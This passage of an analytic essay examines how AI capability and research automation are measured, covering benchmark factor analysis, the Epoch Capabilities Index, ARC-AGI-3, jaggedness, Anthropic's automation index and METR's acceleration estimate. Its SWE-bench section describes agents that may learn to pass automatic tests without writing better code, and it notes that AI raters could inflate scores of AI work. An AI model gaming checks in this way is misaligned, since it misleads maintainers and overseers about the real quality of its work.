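| B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 70 | 80 |

Each test has an average score of 50, and the squared distances of all the scores from 50 add up to 6,800. If we instead use each model's own average as the guess for its score on all three tests, which is 20 for model A, the squared errors add up to 800. The models' averages therefore account for 6,000 of the 6,800, or 88 per cent of the variation.

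*Principal component analysis* is a standard method for finding such numbers. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. In this example, the three weights are equal. It then finds a second sum to account for what remains. Here, this second factor is the difference between maths and office work, and it accounts for the other 12 per cent. Models A and D are relatively better at maths, and B and C at office work.

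Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to real benchmarks created since 2023. The first factor accounts for about half the variation, and all its weights are positive, so a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest. The second factor is barely larger than one that random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weaker at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

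Few models have scores on every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than it is. The number of factors also depends on which tests and models a researcher includes. The *ADELE technical blog* compares two studies from 2023, one of which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while the other found only one.

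Pairs of benchmarks also rank models in similar orders. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But release dates could produce much of this agreement, since GPT-2, from 2019, does worse than a 2025 model on almost anything. If two tests each had a correlation of 0.85 with release date and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would still be about 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85).

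The same difficulty affects comparisons with human intelligence. Psychologists infer a general factor, *g*, from the correlations between people's scores on different tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats 39 models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests, and adds time as a dimension. Time matters because new models are released each year with larger training budgets, which has no equivalent among people who take an IQ test.

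### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

In the invented table, model D may beat model A because practice at coding made it better at everything, which would be spillover, or because its developer spent more on all three skills. A strong common factor likewise means that scores rise together, which could have either cause.

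Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later had the opposite profile, stronger in maths than in software engineering. Epoch AI scores models separately in some subjects, on the same scale as its general index, so a maths score of 170 means the maths results expected of a model with a general score of 170. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

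The weakness seems to have continued in a later version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in November on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering.

These gaps are fairly small. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so the 6-point gap between Astra's maths and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress. Strong spillover between the two subjects would keep the gap small, but so would heavy spending on both.

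Epoch AI suggests a better test: find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, so the unusual tests people hear about may make models look worse than they are.

In a purely contingent world, capabilities could still improve broadly for years, because AI companies can afford data for many tasks. But each improvement would need its own investment. Coding agents could make some of that work cheaper, for example by building training environments, without making the next model better at tasks it wasn't trained on.

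### The pace of the index

Any one benchmark is useful only for a few years, until models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by joining many benchmarks, 41 in Epoch AI's recent account, into one scale. For each benchmark, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* determines how steep the curve is. If *D* is 150 and *a* is 0.2 (invented values), a model with a capability of 140 scores 12 per cent, one at 150 scores 50 per cent and one at 160 scores 88 per cent. Scores from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark show how much harder the new one is, so the scale can extend upwards.

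Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It later put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in writing before they answer. The acceleration therefore coincided with the first reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, before AI agents took over much of the coding at AI companies.

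There is little sign of another large change since then. The best score rose from 142.7 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 155.1 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro), a gain of 12.4 points. Astra scored 166 in September 2026, a further gain of 11 points in nine months, or about 15 a year. If the pace had doubled in 2026, Astra would have scored about 173. A smaller acceleration is possible, because Astra's score could plausibly be off by 3 points in either direction, which would put the 2026 pace between 11 and 19 points a year.

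Automated coding has not yet produced a dramatic acceleration in benchmark scores. It may still have kept progress from slowing, if ideas have become harder to find. New methods also take months to reach a released model, so some of the gains from 2026 may not have appeared yet.

Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. Epoch AI designed the index so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval, as they do for IQ. If the model assumed a differently shaped curve, the same test results could show a slight acceleration or slowdown.

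Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks the index against three other measures. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The second combines several maths tests. The third is WeirdML, in which a model writes code to classify data, with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each predicted results in the following months.

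For the index, the time horizon and the maths tests, two straight lines fit best, with progress two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, so its results could easily fail to show a change of pace.

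The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and maths, where computers can check the answers, so Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks. But computers can also check answers on WeirdML, so its steady trend is weak evidence about work they can't check. If Epoch AI's explanation is right, it would be a bad sign for learning efficiency, because the gains did not fully extend to another coding task where a model gets few attempts and has to learn a lot from each.

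### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest public test of learning efficiency in unfamiliar environments. A model gets no instructions and has to work out by trial and error what its actions do and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that people could solve every environment. It also compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. If a person finishes a level in 50 actions and a model needs 500, the model has solved it too, but learned much less efficiently.

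| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Date of result | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | March 2026 | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | July 2026 | 161.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | September 2026 | 166 |

ARC Prize's scores rose from near zero to well over 50% within six months, while the general index rose by 11 points. This is evidence against the view that learning in new environments stood still while coding improved. The underlying ability probably grew more smoothly than the scores, because a model that understands most of a game still scores very low if it wastes actions or never finishes.

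Astra's 62.7 per cent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison of developers' models. (A *harness* is the software that connects a model to the game.) On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context and preserves the model's reasoning from one action to the next. The difference therefore comes from the harness, not from progress over time. It suggests that Astra fell short on the Standard harness largely because it lost track of its earlier reasoning, not because it couldn't work out the rules.

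OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 per cent of levels (presumably with the adapter) and was a step forward in how efficiently it learned new environments. MindStudio, a software company, thinks the adapter may reflect how people use the model, since products such as ChatGPT may preserve reasoning between steps. However, OpenAI's chart compared the 99.9 per cent with results for older models that had not had the same advantage, so it does not show how much better Astra is at learning.

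Training aimed at the test is also hard to rule out. ARC Prize keeps its scoring games private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. But a developer could build thousands of similar games, which would suit RLVR very well because a computer can easily tell when a player has won. A model trained this way would still have to work out each new game, but its learning efficiency might apply only to small games with clear goals and be of little use in office work where nobody has defined success.

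A stronger test would use environments that differ from the games in more than their rules, such as an unfamiliar accounting program with misleading error messages. If scores in those environments rose along with ARC-AGI-3 scores, it would be much harder to attribute the rise to practice at games.

### Learning that lasts

None of this shows continual learning. With the adapter, Astra keeps its reasoning while it plays, but its weights stay the same. Most benchmarks start each task with a fresh copy of the model, so a model could in principle score perfectly on them without learning anything lasting from its work.

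Epoch AI's board-game test comes closer, but models were still struggling with it in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Opus 5 reached 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 that month. The two results are compatible, because a model may be able to work out a simple game quickly but not develop a strategy for a complicated one. The newsletter came out before Astra, so it doesn't show how well the newest models do.

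Researchers could measure continual learning on the job by comparing an experienced agent with a fresh copy. Suppose an agent that has handled 50 insurance claims gets 70 per cent of the next hundred right, while a fresh copy gets 68 per cent of the same hundred. Experience has added only 2 points. A new employee who went from 40 to 70 per cent over the same period would have gained 30 points, but an ordinary benchmark would give the employee and the experienced agent the same score.

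### Passing the test and doing the job

Scores can also rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure. SWE-bench gives an agent a real problem from an open-source software project and checks its solution with automatic tests. Reed noted that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that pass.

This doesn't necessarily make the trend misleading. If agents went from passing 40 per cent of tasks to passing 80, and maintainers accepted half the passing solutions each time, useful solutions would double from 20 to 40 per cent of tasks. But suppose training on automatic tests taught the agents to pass without writing better code, and the accepted share fell from 60 to 45 per cent. Useful solutions would then rise from 24 to 36 per cent of tasks, an increase of only 50 per cent, while the pass rate doubled.

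Developers can also tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI lists as a weakness of its index. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The common factor reflects only how models compare with one another, so it couldn't have predicted this. If every model in the invented table scored 10 points lower on office work, the first factor would still account for 88 per cent of the variation. The method can't detect a weakness that all models share, and poor vision might be one.

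*Jaggedness* is the usual term for this unevenness, where AI does very well at one task and badly at another that seems no harder to people. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. Those models are now old, but Toner's argument is mostly about why the unevenness might persist. Some work is hard to check, and some depends on context that can't be pasted into a prompt, such as knowing which university administrator to ask when the official guidance is out of date. Opponents may also try to trick the system, and some jobs require physical work.

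Toner questions the common belief that automated AI R&D would remove the unevenness because AI could then fix whatever it was bad at. Better algorithms might help with several of the causes she identifies, but they wouldn't by themselves reveal what the administrator knows. She allows that AI may eventually outdo people at most or all tasks, but thinks forecasters should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them.

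Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, argues that the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best keeps improving while every model still makes basic mistakes somewhere. People therefore see slow or fast progress according to whether they judge AI by its mistakes or its successes. Which view is more useful depends on how the steps of the work combine. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed, and an AI has a 99 per cent chance at each of nine steps but only 30 per cent at the tenth. It would finish 27 per cent of such projects. If a person with a 95 per cent chance takes over the tenth step, the figure rises to 87 per cent. This fits Paleka's view that AI can speed up research without having taste.

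Coey doubts that taste will remain the weak step, because human taste in science probably grew out of abilities that evolution favoured, and AI has matched people at several of these, including recognising faces and producing language. Coey can imagine an AI that rediscovers Einstein's work of 1905 but is still worse than the best human at selling business software. The analogy with faces and language has the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison with explaining jokes, since good scientific judgement leaves far less training data. But the Einstein example usefully suggests that research taste could improve without practical skills also improving.

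In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick finds that as models have improved, their remaining gaps are less often simple errors. He asked Fable 5.2 to find an unsolved question in his field and answer it. The model chose to study whether cheaper registration leads to more new companies, found suitable data from Colorado and Britain, and wrote a paper that Mollick considers better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. This is a rare case of an AI choosing its own research question reasonably well, although Mollick had picked the field and no person has fully checked the results.

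The paper was also 182 pages long. Whenever a reviewing agent criticised it, Fable 5.2 added another analysis and never cut anything. When Mollick asked for a website about a famously difficult literature course, the first version was accurate but dull, and the second looked like a children's game. The model could correct such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it hadn't detected them itself.

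## Records of AI use in research and software work

Researchers at AI companies correct their models in much the same way every day, and the companies keep records of this work. The records cover real research, including parts that no benchmark measures, so they can help show whether large gains in checkable work have sped up research as a whole. Their main weakness is that the companies collect most of the figures and choose which to publish.

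### Code and output at Anthropic

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure is cautious, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude come from other software rather than people.

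Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. The count was steady from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. If an agent uses 400 lines for something an engineer would do in 100, the count quadruples even though the code does the same thing.

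Staff estimates of their own output are lower. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent thought they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The restriction matters because Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have started. In April it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Counting this as four years saved would be misleading if Anthropic would never have spent four years on it.

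Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic risk report, also warned that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get. But METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

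The records also contain some evidence about less clearly defined work. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else, and it found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says the diagnosis would normally take two to three days.

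This goes beyond well-specified coding, but it is still some way from research taste. The cause of the crash was unknown, but anyone could check the fix by seeing whether the jobs still crashed. A Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic notes that changes in the mix of tasks can affect the success rate.

The largest figure, the 52-fold speed-up of a small training script, is probably the least informative about overall progress. It shows a big advantage over people on that task, since a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the script 4 times faster. But Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs haven't sped up nearly as much.

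### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's research work AI does. The ratings use the automation scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026).

| Level | Role of AI in a task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
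| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The share of work at the "leads" level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, according to Mint, and none was at level 5.

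Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that the industry has no standard method. If the models consistently rated too high, the figures for both months would be inflated, but that alone wouldn't explain the rise from 1 to 26 per cent.

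The levels partly measure how much people trust an agent. If an engineer who used to approve each step of an agent's work now checks only the result, the task moves from level 3 to level 4, even if the agent does the same work as before. People usually extend this trust because an agent has become more reliable, so a rise in level probably reflects ability as well, but level and ability needn't rise at the same rate.

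The overall percentage also doesn't show which tasks have changed. Suppose coding and running experiments make up 60 per cent of the work, and choosing and interpreting them the other 40. The index would be 26 per cent if Claude led 26 per cent of both kinds of work, but also if it led 43 per cent of the coding and running and none of the choosing and interpreting. Only an even spread across both kinds would suggest that AI was taking over work that needs taste.

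### Whether research progress has doubled

None of these figures measures how fast the models themselves improve. Anthropic has set a threshold for this, which is AI speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this point. In September it still reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, although the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

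An eightfold rise in code with less than a doubling of progress does not show that AI failed to help with the harder parts of research, because research also needs compute. Suppose, for illustration, that progress were proportional to the square root of researchers' output multiplied by compute. If output rose fourfold and compute stayed the same, progress would only double, even if AI had improved every part of the researchers' work equally.

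Anthropic invited METR to check its claim. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal test scores and information about how Anthropic trains its models, and interviewed staff. METR's best estimate was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), at least on tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

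One of METR's main pieces of evidence was a chart of Anthropic's test scores for every model it had built, including three that were better than any public model. Scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, but the Epoch Capabilities Index for released models showed little change of pace during 2026. Thezvi argues that the internal models explain the difference. Someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from a factor of about 1.7 to about 1.9.

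Such a chart needs consistent dates. Suppose a company usually releases a model three months after finishing it. If a researcher dated older models by their release and the newest by their completion, a gain that took 15 months would seem to have taken 12, and progress would look 25 per cent faster than it was. This error could account for part of an apparent doubling, but not all of it.

METR ruled out extra computing power as the source of the acceleration. It thought that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. However, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR admits that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The result is easier to trust because it went against expectations. Thezvi reports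 that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold depends on the baseline. Making two years of progress in one year means gaining one extra year. If 80 per cent of that gain is due to AI, AI added 0.8 years, slightly less than a doubling. But researchers were already using AI in the earlier period, so its full effect compared with having no AI would be larger. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy.

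METR's finding is good evidence that automated coding and experiments feed back into capability on measured tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the gains spread beyond those tasks, because a model could improve on them twice as fast without learning more efficiently or choosing better problems. The narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe would produce much the same finding.

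### Claims from OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so the success rate alone would overstate what the agents could do by themselves.

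OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from close to zero in February to around $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August, according to a chart from OpenAI's account that Willison (2026) reproduces. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. At $600 a day, a researcher would use about $150,000 worth of AI in 250 working days. A company presumably wouldn't pay this much for agents it found useless, but spending is an input to research, so it is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes.

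In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, researchers' use of the agents has grown much faster than the agents' ability to do the work OpenAI most wants to automate. He also estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold, compared with the roughly 0.56 that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

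Naam says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economics blogger who published his essay found the case cogent but thought it rested on many assumptions. He also questioned how much the dispute matters in practice, since he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most areas even without an explosion. METR's later finding counts against the claim that AI isn't speeding up research, but it doesn't refute Naam's estimate of the loop, because AI can double the pace of progress once without making it keep accelerating.

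Statements from other companies since October are less precise. According to *2027*, on the personal blog of therandomarchivist, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 28 October that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster. The same blog reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Both companies were describing their own systems, and neither separated coding from research judgement.

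### Code and releases on GitHub

A much larger set of records comes from outside the AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It includes three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

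The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three, compared with using no AI. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes. In a *pull request*, a developer asks others to review changes and add them to a project. A *release* is a version packaged for use.

| Activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
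| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every step from writing code to releasing software. With autocomplete alone, lines of code also rose far more than releases, by 228 per cent compared with 10 per cent.

Developers chose when to adopt these tools, and they might have done so just as they became busy. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption. The researchers also repeated the comparison for coding tools without AI, to check that adopting any new tool didn't produce the same result.

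Randomised trials avoid this problem but include fewer people and often test older tools. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19 per cent less productive, while other studies found gains of 35 to 40 per cent.

Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, but the data don't show which.

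AI research differs from this partly because an AI company can use a better training method at once, without waiting for customers to find it. The study also leaves out most internal company software and has no direct measure of quality. Still, it is a reason for caution about Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Code is an early stage of the work, and the rise in final output could easily be much smaller.

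### Why one slow stage limits the whole

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by assuming that each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If *A* is the amount of AI-assisted work, *H* is human effort and the two have equal weight (an invented simplification), the output is

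(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

With *A* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. If *A* doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If *A* rises tenfold, output rises by 26 per cent, and further increases in *A* cannot raise it beyond that. A second stage of the same kind reduces this gain to about 10 per cent, and a third reduces it to about 5.

These figures show that part of the work is slow, but not which part. For example, suppose two research teams each take ten days over a project, including four days of coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 days and each team works 1.56 times as fast. Team A spends the other six days deciding what to test and what the results mean, while team B spends them waiting for chips.

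| Change after the coding speed-up | Team A (judgement) | Team B (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 days | 6.4 days |
| Twice as many chips | 6.4 days | 3.4 days |
| A new model that halves the time needed for judgement | 3.4 days | 6.4 days |

Team A's record is what we would expect from weak spillover, with the AI much better at coding than at judgement. But team B's overall speed would be the same even if its AI had excellent judgement, because the experiments would still have to wait. It would also be the same if people spent the six days reviewing code instead.

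Real teams are harder to classify, because a queue for chips may partly reflect poor choices about what to run. Anthropic reports a bottleneck in code review, and also far more new ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue. This backlog could reflect a shortage of staff and chips, or of the judgement needed to discard most of the ideas quickly.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

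Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a set of measurements that companies, governments and outside researchers could collect. Several would help to identify the slow stage:

- **Researchers' time.** Time-tracking software could record how many hours go on coding, review and planning. If coding hours fell while review hours rose, review would be the likely bottleneck.
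- **Use of compute.** Companies could report how they divide their chips between different activities. Adding the time that experiments spend in a queue would show more directly whether chips are scarce.
- **Randomised comparisons.** Companies could compare people and AI on the same research tasks. Chan and colleagues consider these trials much more work than staff surveys, but they don't depend on people guessing how they would have performed without AI.
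- **Staff and spending.** The number of researchers, and the share of the budget that goes to capital instead of labour, would show whether AI was replacing people in practice.

Chan and colleagues stress that no single measurement tracks automation perfectly, so companies should combine several. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Toner and colleagues point out that the public currently depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies.

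Epoch AI's list of AI R&D tasks would make such records more detailed. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. One task listed for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI lists over sixty tasks in six categories, some as specific as watching a training run for faults. It split tasks whose parts AI might automate at very different times, and took particular care with tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method.

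A company could sort its records by these tasks, separating "writing experiment code" from "deciding what experiment to run next", which would make Anthropic's 26 per cent much easier to interpret. If Claude took the lead on most coding tasks over several generations of models while its role in choosing experiments hardly changed, that would be evidence of weak spillover, regardless of overall speed. If its role grew in both, the company would still have to check whether it had trained the models directly on research decisions.

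Epoch AI describes its ratings as quite subjective and expects the list to need revision. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems might not need to write each other memos about their results. AI could also make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, which a list based on today's jobs would miss.
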